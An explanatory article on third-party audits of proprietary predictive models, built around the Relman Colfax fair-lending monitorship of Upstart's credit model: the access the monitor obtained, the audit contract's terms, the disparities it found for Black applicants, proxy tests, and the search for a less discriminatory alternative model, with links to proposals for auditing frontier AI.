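# Third-party audit access to proprietary predictive models, and what it means for auditing frontier AI

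## What is a third-party audit of a proprietary model?

A third-party audit of a proprietary model is an examination by an auditor who is independent of both the company that built the model and the institution that uses it, and who has agreed access to non-public information. Banks use such models to choose borrowers, and schools and colleges use them to identify students who may drop out. The institution often licenses the model from a company and knows little about how it works, and the people it is used to assess know even less. The fullest example of outside access is the monitorship of the online lender Upstart, from 2020 to 2024. Similar audits have since been proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check developers' safety claims with "deep, secure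 access to non-public information".

A third-party audit of a proprietary model concerns four parties. The vendor builds and owns the model. The deploying institution, such as a bank or a college, uses the model to make or inform decisions. The person scored is the loan applicant or student, who may never have heard of the vendor. The auditor examines the model on behalf of someone who cannot examine it themselves. A lender that builds its own model is both the vendor and the deploying institution.

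### From past records to a decision

A predictive-risk model is a statistical model that scores people by the likelihood of an outcome such as default or dropping out. To build one for lending, the vendor collects records of past borrowers: what the lender knew about each at the time of application (income, debts, length of credit history) and whether each repaid. A training algorithm then searches for the formula that comes closest to reproducing those outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula is

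p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where the x's are the facts about a borrower, the b's are weights that the algorithm adjusts during training, and p is the predicted probability of default. Other models combine hundreds of small decision trees, but there too facts about a person go in and a number comes out. The vendor tests the formula on records that it kept out of the training, and then applies it to people whose outcome nobody yet knows.

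To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a cutoff, such as a predicted default rate of 12 percent, above which the bank refuses the loan. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the same sequence in hiring, where software sorts a résumé into a job category, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold. The bank may set the cutoff while the vendor sets the formula, so an auditor who looks only at the formula can miss a disparity that the cutoff produces.

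### Which examinations count as audits

In general terms, an audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation's actions or properties, evaluating it, and reporting the result to those concerned. This definition closely follows the wording in *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). Three related activities fit parts of it.

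An internal review is carried out by the vendor's own staff or by staff of the bank that uses the model. These reviewers benefit from their access to the company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) contrasts internal reviewers, who can trace a fault back into the company's processes, with outsiders who see only a model's outputs. But internal reviewers also have a stake in what they find. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) counts even the model evaluations that US banks carry out under SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve supervisory letter, as internal reviews.

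A regulator examines a model under its legal powers, so it does not need the vendor's agreement. However, *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that data protection authorities may have the authority to audit algorithms but can lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways.

Outsiders can also investigate a product without the vendor's help. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) fed job applicants' profiles to Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products whose vendors claim they can predict personality from a résumé or a social media page. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. The researchers needed no one's permission to obtain this damaging result, but they could not look inside either product for the cause.

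Scholars disagree about whether work of this sort is an audit at all. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) traces two meanings of the word. Some use it for verification and compliance, as in accounting, while others take it from the "audit studies" that US government economists devised to detect racial discrimination in housing. Housing testers did not ask landlords for their files, and *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) similarly counts as an audit any independent assessment of a definite target against stated expectations, so long as its purpose is accountability. It includes the work of journalists and civil society. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits such outsiders with some of the most important discoveries in the field, but notes that their work is "not conventionally considered audits". Lam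 and colleagues agree and require formal access. Inioluwa Deborah Raji is an author on both sides, so the disagreement is probably more about vocabulary than about the worth of outside work. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) would resolve it by using "third party audit" for outsiders with internal access and "black box audit" for those without.

Raji and colleagues surveyed thirteen audit schemes, in fields ranging from organic food to nursing homes, and in every one the auditor had some access to otherwise confidential information. An outsider without such access can show that a model is faulty, but can rarely show that it is sound.

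Hartmann and colleagues apply a stricter test of independence, reserving "third party" for bodies with no contract with the developer, and Birhane and colleagues class any auditor with such a contract as internal. Taken literally, this would rule out most third-party audits with agreed access, because a vendor that opens its model will want at least a confidentiality agreement. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the audited company, provided that there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. This view seems more workable, and it shifts attention to the terms of the contract. Access is also not enough by itself. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, also calls for independent auditors and adherence to a standard. It finds both lacking and concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal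 audit.

### Kinds of access, and what each can settle

Suppose that a bank licenses a credit model and refuses anyone whose predicted default rate exceeds 12 percent. In one year 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants apply. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats the two groups fairly, and the vendor opens its doors by degrees. (The example is invented, and it supposes that the auditor knows each applicant's race, which is often untrue in practice.)

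At the start, the auditor has only *published documents*. The vendor states on its website that the model does not use race and that it leads to more approvals than conventional credit scores. The auditor now knows which claims to test but has not yet tested them.

*Aggregate results* come next. The bank approved 4,800 of the white applicants, or 60 percent, and 900 of the Black applicants, or 45 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75, meaning a Black applicant was three-quarters as likely to get a loan as a white applicant. Totals like these can be used as evidence. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which examined a fraud-detection algorithm of the Dutch tax administration using only tables of right and wrong predictions. The analysis later served in court as evidence of indirect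 discrimination. But the auditor of the credit model cannot tell from totals whether the gap reflects a real difference in default risk, and has to trust the bank's counting.

An auditor with *individual records and outcomes* can compare the outcomes of people who received similar scores. For example, if 9 percent of the white borrowers to whom the model gave a default risk of 8 to 10 percent defaulted, but only 5 percent of the Black borrowers in that band did, the model overstated the risk of lending to Black applicants. The news organisation ProPublica used data of this kind, obtained through a public records request, when it examined COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in 2016. In the lending case, the auditor still cannot know whether the applicants whom the bank refused would have repaid. The records also cover only the people who happened to apply, who differ from one another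 in many ways at once.

The *ability to query the model* removes that second difficulty, because the auditor can make up applicants. With this black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. The auditor submits one application twice, changing only the address, and the predicted default rate rises from 10 to 13 percent, which turns an approval into a refusal. Cen and Alur liken querying to crash-testing a car and regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, since it yields evidence about the model actually in use. But querying does not reveal what the system looks up once it has the address.

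Among the 200 entries in the *variable list*, the auditor finds the median house price in the applicant's neighbourhood. It may be a proxy, a variable that predicts mainly because it stands in for a protected trait such as race. The auditor asks for its values in the past records and checks whether house prices still predict default among borrowers of the same race. Here they barely do, which suggests the variable is a proxy. The vendor replies that the model would be less accurate without house prices, and the auditor cannot check that claim from the list.

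With *retraining*, the auditor can use the vendor's data and method to fit the model again without house prices. Accuracy on fresh records hardly changes, white applicants' approval rate stays at 60 percent, and Black applicants' rises to 51 percent, for an AIR of 0.85. The auditor has found a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a different model that serves the same business purpose with smaller disparities. Outsiders sometimes build a rough copy without the vendor's help, as the French association La Quadrature du Net did in 2023 with a family allowance fund's fraud model. Cen and Alur stress that the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so findings about a copy may not hold for the original even when the vendor cooperates.

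To examine the original model, the auditor needs *source code and internals*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls full access "white-box" and partial access "grey-box". For a neural network, white-box access includes the weights, the internal activations and the ability to train the model further. In the bank's system, the auditor finds a rule, separate from the formula, that refuses anyone whose bank account is less than a year old. Queries could have exposed the rule, but none of the auditor's invented applicants had an account that new. The code does not show why the rule is there.

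The last kind of access is to *staff and internal documents*. Brundage and colleagues' list for frontier developers includes interviews, internal reports, approval emails and board minutes, and most of these would also be useful in an audit of a lender. The auditor reads in the vendor's files that the vendor's data scientists tried the model without house prices two years earlier and that managers rejected that version. This can matter a good deal in law because, as Cen and Alur point out, much of US law considers intent, which an auditor can't establish by querying the model.

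The order is for convenience, and real auditors have combinations of access that don't follow it. Hartmann and colleagues mention researchers who received only documentation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that how much access is enough depends on the question the audit is meant to answer.

### The six terms of an audit

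Two auditors with the same access can deserve very different degrees of trust. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may function no differently from a company's audit of itself when the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has to do little afterwards. Audit arrangements can be compared on six terms: choice of auditor, payment, access, duration, publication and remedy. Most of the evidence on these terms comes from older industries, and Raji and colleagues have collected it.

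*Choice of auditor* means who selects the auditor, and *payment* means who pays. Car owners who can choose their own inspector favour lenient ones. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. Even so, the audited company both selects and pays the auditor in six of the ten third-party schemes in the survey, including the audit of US companies' accounts, with accreditation of auditors as a safeguard.

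*Access* covers which of the kinds of access described above the vendor must grant and who chooses the material. A study of factory audits conducted by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that they omitted major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. *Duration* is how long the same auditor stays. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays also learns where to look. Vendors also update their models, which gives auditors another reason to stay. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues think a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

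*Publication* concerns who controls what the public reads. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, handled the announcement itself and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. *Remedy* means what follows if the vendor refuses access or disregards the findings. Employers in New York City who use an automated hiring tool without a yearly bias audit risk penalties of up to $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur's comparison of audit laws, while a large online platform that breaches the European Union's Digital Services Act risks up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, a vendor may face no penalty for refusing access.

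Vendors give three main reasons to refuse access. The first is trade secrecy. Cen and Alur judge that the training procedure is arguably a commercial model's most valuable intellectual property, and the more an auditor sees, the easier it becomes to rebuild the product. The second is privacy, since the records describe real borrowers or students. The third is security. Goyal and colleagues note that query access alone can be enough to reconstruct some of a model's characteristics or extract some of its training data. These are strong reasons not to hand over source code or raw records, but weak reasons to withhold aggregate results. Even for the most sensitive material, they are better reasons for careful handling than for refusal. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under terms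 that control its use.

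## What access did the monitor of Upstart's lending model obtain?

Upstart launched its online lending platform in 2014 with the stated aim of reaching borrowers whose credit histories were too short for conventional scoring. Its model considers an applicant's education and employment alongside the usual credit records. At first one bank, Cross River, made all the loans, and other banks joined later. Upstart is therefore the vendor, and the banks are the deploying institutions. The audit of Upstart's model began with a dispute over the education data.

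### The complaint and Upstart's reply

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, published a report called *Educational Redlining*. ("Redlining" originally meant refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones.) The group had entered hypothetical borrowers into Upstart's online quote tool. Each was 24, lived in New York City, held a bachelor's degree and wanted $30,000 to refinance student loans. They had the same job, income and savings, and differed only in which college they had attended. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later audited the model, summarised the results in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports under that title. Over the life of the loan, the New York University graduate would have paid $3,499 less than the graduate of Howard University, a historically Black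 institution, and $1,724 less than the graduate of New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving one.

Upstart disputed the findings. The group had made 26 requests over two and a half months, all with one person's credit report, and Upstart replied that both the credit report and the model had changed during that time. It also pointed out that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than roughly half of the 26 hypothetical applicants. The group answered that no relevant change in the credit score fell within the period of its study. It could not prove its case, because an outsider who queries a live product cannot keep the model from changing, but even Upstart attributed only about half of the price differences to the changes in the credit report and the model.

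The advocates learned more from information that Upstart gave to a group of US senators, who had opened their own inquiry. Upstart sorted some 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their incoming students' average admission-test scores, and more than 95 percent of historically Black colleges fell into the bottom half. In July 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, wrote to Upstart that this practice had an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers.

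Upstart denied wrongdoing but changed the model. It stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose, with invented figures, that graduates of such colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of one of them earn $44,000. The model then treats that college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges, even if graduates elsewhere earn far more. Upstart made these changes before the audit began. The auditor tested only the changed model, and nobody independent examined the version that the advocates had complained about.

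The two organisations and Upstart signed an agreement on 1 December 2020. In the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Fair Lending Testing Agreement* (2020), the Fund's lawyer Ashok Chandran described the agreement as one of the first arrangements for ongoing, systematic monitoring of a private lending algorithm for bias. Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu hoped the transparency of the process would "lay out a path for others".

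### Who chose the auditor, and who paid

The parties named Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm in Washington, as the auditor in their contract, NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The firm engaged Sentrana, a machine learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS, and calls all three "the Monitor". Upstart could dismiss the firm only for good cause, which it had to explain to the advocates in writing beforehand. All the parties then had to agree on a successor within 30 days. Each day without an auditor added a day to the agreement, so Upstart could not shorten the audit by delaying the replacement.

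Upstart paid all the fees, up to a total of $1.75 million. If the first twelve months cost more than $600,000, the parties had to meet and negotiate savings, which could include fewer reports. The fee could not depend on the Monitor's conclusions. The Monitor did not act as Upstart's lawyer, so Upstart could not claim legal privilege over the Monitor's work. The Monitor also promised not to trade in Upstart's securities while the agreement lasted.

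This was not a third-party audit under the strict definition of Hartmann and colleagues, which rules out any contract with the developer. But although Upstart paid the auditor, its critics had accepted the choice, and Upstart could not easily dismiss the auditor. The budget was a weaker safeguard. The contract did not define "good cause", but the $600,000 threshold was exact, and a thorough first year could have led to negotiations over how much the Monitor would do in the second.

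Some evidence suggests that the money did not buy the Monitor's agreement. In Relman Colfax's final *Fair Lending Monitorship* report (2024), the Monitor rejected Upstart's technical arguments on the main point in dispute and described the resulting impasse. The same report praises Upstart for taking "significant steps to make available data and other information". This praise deserves a little caution because Upstart had the right to comment on the draft.

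### What the contract allowed the Monitor to see and publish

Upstart promised to provide, within a reasonable time, the data, documents and other information the Monitor needed for its tests. The Monitor chose the tests after consulting the parties, and could change them later if it consulted them again. This gave it more control than an auditor who must follow a list of checks written by the company.

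The main limit on the Monitor's access was that Upstart did not have to disclose "sensitive proprietary technical information about its Model such as source code", or specific algorithmic information, beyond what the Monitor determined to be reasonably necessary for its work. The natural reading is that the Monitor could have insisted on seeing source code if it had judged this necessary. However, a comma after "source code" allows a stricter reading, in which the Monitor's judgement applied only to the algorithmic information and Upstart could withhold the code regardless. The parties left practical details, such as the method of access and data security, to a separate agreement between Upstart and the Monitor.

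The Monitor's term was two years from the publication of the first periodic report, with a new report due every four months. In April 2021 the Monitor announced a schedule of seven periodic reports, ending in October 2023. Three were made public, in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. The overview on Relman Colfax's website gives no reason for the smaller number. The Monitor needed the time because the model kept changing. Relman Colfax's third *Fair Lending Monitorship* report (2022) describes how Upstart updated the model before the Monitor had finished analysing the previous version.

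Each periodic report had two versions. The full version, with the results of every test, went to Upstart and the two advocacy organisations, who had to keep it confidential. The public got a summary. Before a report came out, the parties had two weeks to comment on the draft in writing, and the Monitor then had 30 days to try to settle their objections with them. If they still disagreed, the Monitor decided the final wording.

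The Monitor could not publish the specific results of any test, or any proprietary or commercially sensitive information. It had to consider Upstart's legitimate business needs before including a recommendation in a public report. All sides also agreed to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that no public report would suggest that Upstart was legally liable. However, the parties agreed in advance to treat every education-related variable as public knowledge, so that Upstart could not use secrecy to block discussion of the subject that had started the dispute.

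Because of the ban, Relman Colfax's second *Fair Lending Monitorship* report (2021) states that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below the Monitor's threshold of 0.90 but does not give the ratio, so a reader cannot tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The advocates were entitled to the full version, which included the ratio, but they were not allowed to share it.

### What each side gave up

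The advocates promised that, during the term of the agreement, they would not sue Upstart over possible violations of the two main federal laws against lending discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, or represent anyone else who did. They withdrew a request for information they had sent in August 2020. They also agreed not to publicly disparage any no-action letter that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued to Upstart over its use of artificial intelligence and alternative data. In a no-action letter, the CFPB states that it does not currently intend to take action against a company. Upstart had received its latest one the day before the parties signed the agreement.

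This was a considerable concession for two organisations whose influence rests on lawsuits and public criticism, but it was limited. The promise not to sue bound only them, so regulators and borrowers with other lawyers could still go to court. The two organisations could also still criticise Upstart's model, as long as they did not criticise the regulator's letter and kept the test results confidential.

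Upstart agreed to adopt the Monitor's recommendations within a "commercially reasonable time" and to maintain them until the agreement ended. It could use its own technical means if they achieved an equivalent improvement. As written, this is a strong commitment, since many auditors can only advise.

The remedy for a refused recommendation was much weaker. If Upstart did not change its mind within 30 days of receiving notice, the advocates could terminate the agreement and sue under the discrimination laws. They could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt the recommendation, because all parties had agreed not to bring legal action to enforce the terms. The only exception was for confidentiality, which Upstart could ask a court to protect by injunction, even after the agreement had ended.

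The prospect of a discrimination suit probably kept the arrangement in place. That threat was weakened because, if the advocates had withdrawn and sued, they would still have had to keep the Monitor's full reports confidential and could not have relied on them unless a court or regulator ordered disclosure. Upstart eventually declined one important recommendation, and the monitorship ended with the disagreement unresolved.

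### How the model turns an application into an offer

Applicants first have to meet the banks' own minimum requirements, such as a verifiable identity, a minimum credit score and no recent bankruptcy. Anyone who fails the requirements of every partner bank gets no offer, and the model never assesses them. Everyone else goes through three stages.

In the first stage, a machine learning model predicts each borrower's probability of default and probability of prepayment, which means paying the loan off early. Prepayment matters because a loan that ends early earns less interest. Upstart combines the two predictions to estimate how much cash the loan will bring in. The model uses credit bureau records, what applicants state about themselves and other information available at the time of application. Upstart says it uses more than 1,500 variables.

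In the second stage, a pricing engine turns the predictions into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan to the borrower. In the third, an approval engine compares that rate with the banks' limits. For example, an applicant with a rate of 33 percent would receive an expensive offer if one eligible bank accepts rates up to 35 percent, but no offer if every eligible bank stops at 30 percent.

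Upstart's model therefore has no fixed cutoff for default risk. A refusal means the price exceeded every eligible bank's maximum, and a disparity that starts in the first stage can appear in either approvals or prices. The Monitor notes that a bank with a low maximum may refuse more applicants, which widens the gap in approvals, while a bank with a high maximum approves more of them and may show a wider gap in prices. An auditor with access to only the first stage could not tell which would happen.

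### What the Monitor received

Upstart supplied data on people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met the requirements of at least one bank. The Monitor left out all other applicants, reasoning that the model had not assessed them. It checked whether the banks' requirements changed the make-up of the applicant pool in that quarter, and found that each protected group's share was very similar before and after the requirements were applied.

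To compare groups, the Monitor also needed to know which groups each applicant belonged to. Outside mortgage lending, creditors usually have no record of an applicant's race or sex, so Upstart provided its own estimates. For race and national origin it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which calculates probabilities from a person's surname and where they live. An applicant whom the method considers equally likely to be Black or non-Hispanic white counts as half a person in each group. Upstart estimated sex from first names and took age from the date of birth. Any systematic error in these estimates would affect every disparity the Monitor measured. But Upstart had not designed the method to make its model look fairer. It used the same estimates in its reports to the CFPB, which also estimates race this way. The Monitor did not test for disparities affecting American Indian or multiracial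 applicants, because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

For the first stage, the Monitor obtained the model's risk predictions and a list of the base variables available to the model. Most were ordinary credit data. The others included the average income of graduates of the applicant's college, the year of the latest degree and attendance at a coding bootcamp. When the Monitor tested whether any variable was a proxy for race or national origin, it saw generic titles instead of many of the real names, of which it writes that it lacked "full awareness" at that point. A statistician can still test whether an unnamed variable predicts race, but can't judge whether it has a sensible connection with repaying a loan. The Monitor decided not to judge variables on their substance anyway, except to confirm that none was itself a protected trait.

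The Monitor could pass first-stage predictions through Upstart's later stages and observe the resulting APRs and decisions. It gave every applicant the same loan term and the median requested amount, and it applied the limits of a single bank, which accounted for much of Upstart's business and accepted the highest rates. These choices removed differences unrelated to the model. The approval rates are therefore simulated and show how the model would treat identical requests at one lenient bank. A stricter bank might have produced a wider gap.

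The most valuable permission was to train alternative models. The Monitor used what it calls a Facsimile Baseline Model, a close copy of Upstart's first stage. It selected a combination of Upstart's variables, tuned the training settings, trained a new model and measured its accuracy and disparities. It repeated this for many combinations, looking for one that reduced disparities without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Since a copy can behave differently from the original, a promising candidate was retrained inside Upstart's own systems. Its predictions were then run through Upstart's software for the later stages to show what prices and decisions would result.

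This goes well beyond black-box access, but it did not require the Monitor to read Upstart's source code. For this kind of search, the code may have mattered less than a faithful copy of the model, the training data and a way to check the results on the real system.

### Who ran the computations

Independence also depends on who produced the numbers, which the Monitor often but not always makes clear. The table draws on the second, third and final reports.

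| Computation | Who ran it |
|---|---|
| Estimates of applicants' race, sex and age group | Upstart |
| Disparities at each stage, first quarter of 2021 | The Monitor, on Upstart's data; Upstart also ran its own analyses |
| Disparities at each stage, third quarter of 2021 | The Monitor, on Upstart's data |
| Approval disparities, first quarter of 2022 | Upstart; the Monitor did not repeat its stage-by-stage analysis |
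| Proxy tests for race and national origin | The Monitor |
| Construction of the facsimile | Not stated |
| Search for alternative models in the facsimile | The Monitor |
| Second training inside Upstart's systems | Not stated |
| Upstart's later, improved search method | Upstart; the Monitor saw a summary and did not validate the details |

The figures for early 2022 are the clearest case in which the Monitor relied on Upstart's word. The Monitor says it did so to prioritise other analyses. The risk of relying on these figures seems modest. For early 2021, the Monitor's own results agreed with Upstart's internal ones on which group faced a significant disparity in approvals. Upstart's 2022 figures were also unfavourable to the company, so a wish to look good cannot easily explain them.

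The second report does not identify who ran the second training inside Upstart's systems. This is a more serious gap in the record, because that training was the check on whether the facsimile could be trusted. If Upstart's staff ran it, the Monitor depended on them to run its candidates faithfully. If the Monitor's consultants ran it, they had a level of access to a commercial lending model that few outsiders have had.

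The training records covered only loans that Upstart had approved and the applicant had accepted, so they could not show where earlier versions of the model had wrongly refused applicants. The Monitor acknowledges in the third report that this limitation weakens both Upstart's model and any alternative trained on the same records.

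## What did the Upstart monitor find, and what went unchecked?

The Monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a rate more than a tenth lower than the rate for white applicants. It also found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap, with some loss of measured accuracy. When the monitorship ended, Upstart and the Monitor still had not agreed on how much accuracy a lender has to give up to reduce a disparity.

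### The disparate impact test and its two measures

During the monitorship, US law recognised two kinds of lending discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means basing a credit decision on a protected trait, such as race or sex, or on a close proxy for one. The lender needs no hostile motive to be liable, and a good business reason may not help. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In the initial report of April 2021, Relman Colfax set out the three questions that decide a disparate impact case:

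1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, would another model serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the plaintiff has to prove that the alternative exists. The Monitor's access is valuable in large part because a plaintiff can hardly show that a better model exists without the data to train one.

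To answer the first question, the Monitor compared all Black applicants with all non-Hispanic white applicants, without adjusting for credit scores or other measures of risk. Adjusting makes sense when loan officers use their discretion, because it shows whether they treated similar applicants alike. In an automated model, it could hide a gap that the credit score itself causes. That gap disappears when one compares only people with equal scores, even though a different score might predict default just as well and cause a smaller gap. However, an unadjusted gap proves little by itself, and the Monitor states in each report on its tests that its findings do not establish a violation.

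For approvals, the Monitor used the adverse impact ratio:

AIR = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a model approves 2,800 of 5,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants. The approval rates are 56 and 48 percent, so the ratio is 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.86. At the white rate, 560 Black applicants would have been approved, 80 more than were. The Monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a concern, and 24 more approvals of Black applicants would raise it to that level. The Monitor also required the difference in approval rates to exceed two standard deviations, because a small sample can produce a gap by chance. Here the difference is more than four standard deviations. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, it would be about one and a half, and the Monitor would not have pursued it.

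Prices vary along a scale, so for them the Monitor used the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) / standard deviation across all applicants

If the average offer is 24 percent a year for Black applicants and 22 percent for white applicants, and the standard deviation is 8 points, the SMD is 0.25. This gap would pass because the Monitor's threshold was 0.30, although it adds $200 a year in interest on a $10,000 balance. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gap would give an SMD of 0.40 and fail.

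Both thresholds are conventions. In employment cases, US agencies often apply a "four-fifths" rule, under which the ratio of 0.86 would be acceptable. Relman Colfax explained in the second report that lending deserves a stricter standard because a modeller can alter a credit model and measure the effect, whereas an employer often can't tell whether a different hiring test would be valid or would narrow the gap. A threshold also allows some trade-offs between groups. The Monitor imagined an alternative model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every decrease counted, the tiny drop for women might rule this model out.

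### Disparities in approvals and prices

The results come from the second report (November 2021) and the third (September 2022). The initial report contained no tests, and the final report of March 2024 added no figures on disparities.

| Applicants tested | Who computed the result | Approvals | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 (second report) | The Monitor | Below 0.90 for Black applicants; unfavourable to women but not below 0.90; favourable to Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and older applicants | Gaps for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, none above 0.30 |
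| Third quarter of 2021 (third report) | The Monitor | Below 0.90 for Black applicants | No separate result |
| First quarter of 2022 (third report) | Upstart | Below 0.90 for Black applicants; unfavourable to Hispanic and female applicants but not below 0.90 | No separate result |

The finding for Black applicants is the best supported, since it held in all three quarters and the Monitor computed it independently in two of them. In the third quarter of 2021, it held with and without the adjustments Upstart makes to its model's output, such as those for economic cycles. The result for Hispanic applicants changed direction between early 2021 and early 2022, but the Monitor computed the earlier figure and Upstart computed the later one, so the change may reflect a difference in method rather than in the model.

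For early 2021, the Monitor reported that the gap between Black and white applicants in predicted lifetime default risk was below 0.30. For the third quarter, it reported a gap above 0.30 in the model's risk scores, before Upstart turned them into prices or decisions. The Monitor described the two quarters as consistent and did not discuss the difference. Either the gap had grown or the Monitor had measured something slightly different.

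The parties made the finding on prices sound better than it was. In a joint press release, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF, Upstart, and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Second in a Series* (2021), they inferred from the absence of significant price disparities that protected groups had not received unfair offers. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that the Monitor "did not find pricing disparities", although the Monitor had found some, all below its threshold.

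Upstart replied that the approval gap for Black applicants is "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The Monitor's experience partly supports this, since it had often found a significant disparity for at least one group in other credit models. But a common gap may still be avoidable, which is why the law includes a third question.

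### Did any variable stand in for a protected trait?

The Monitor tested separately for disparate treatment. It defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. A model can contain a close proxy without producing a gap in approvals, and vice versa.

The test had two stages. In the first, the Monitor used Upstart's variables to try to predict each borrower's race or national origin, sex, and whether the borrower was 62 or older. If the variables can't predict a trait, they can hardly be standing in for it. The Monitor trained two fairly simple models, a logistic regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), and compared them with guesses that used only each group's share of borrowers. It scored all of them by F1:

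F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a model that identifies older borrowers, precision is the share of people it labels "older" who really are older, and recall is the share of all older borrowers it labels "older". A perfect model scores 1 on both.

| Trait | Guessing from group shares | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
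| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

For race, national origin and sex, the Monitor judged the improvement over guessing too small to matter. It then ranked the variables by how much each one revealed about the trait, and none reached the level that would have prompted further tests. It concluded that no single variable was likely to be a proxy for these traits. This seems reasonable, though the evidence is better for race than for sex. The Monitor gave no cutoff for a meaningful improvement, and an improvement of 0.10 for sex is not obviously negligible. It also had to use estimates of race and sex, and random errors in those estimates would tend to make the variables look less revealing than they are.

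For age, by contrast, Upstart's variables did predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, as one might expect when so much credit data records how long something has lasted. So the Monitor went on to the second stage. It trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, each time with and without the variables that best predicted age. A variable that helps only by separating old from young should be useless within either group. Removing the variables reduced performance slightly, but the reduction was statistically significant in at least one of the two groups.

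The Monitor concluded from this that the variables were not acting *solely* as proxies for age. It also wrote that it had no evidence that their value was *largely* due to age, but the test is weaker evidence on that point, because a variable could get most of its value from age and still show a small remaining effect. "Younger" borrowers also range from their twenties to 61, so a variable such as graduation year can still track age within the group.

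The Monitor paid special attention to variables that lenders do not traditionally use. These were the graduation year of the applicant's latest degree and a group of variables that the Monitor kept unnamed for confidentiality. For the unnamed group, it relied partly on an analysis from Upstart, which showed that the variables made nearly identical contributions to the predictions for older and younger applicants. After seeing the preliminary results, Upstart wrote down a policy, which it said it had already been following, of truncating variables that reveal age. For example, a model might treat every account open for ten years or more as ten years old. Because the Monitor had found correlations with age even after Upstart's truncation, it recommended truncating non-traditional variables more heavily, and Upstart agreed. The legal risk was lower than for race, because lenders may consider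 age directly in a sound scoring system if they do not count it against older applicants.

### The search for an alternative model

After finding a gap in approvals, the Monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It searched only for alternatives to the machine learning model that predicts default and prepayment, expecting that smaller disparities in that model's predictions would lead to smaller disparities in prices and approvals. Each candidate used only some of Upstart's variables, and the Monitor retuned and retrained it before comparing it with the existing model.

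There were too many combinations of variables to try them all, so an optimisation program used the results of earlier attempts to choose which to try next. The program considered race when comparing candidate models, but no candidate used race to score applicants. The Monitor directed the search towards models with smaller gaps in predicted default and left prepayment for possible later work.

To be recommended, a candidate model had to do more than narrow the gap. It could not create a new significant disparity for another group or worsen an existing one, and it had to satisfy ordinary standards of model validation. It also could not predict risk much less accurately for some groups than for others, and its overall performance could not be "meaningfully worse" than the existing model's.

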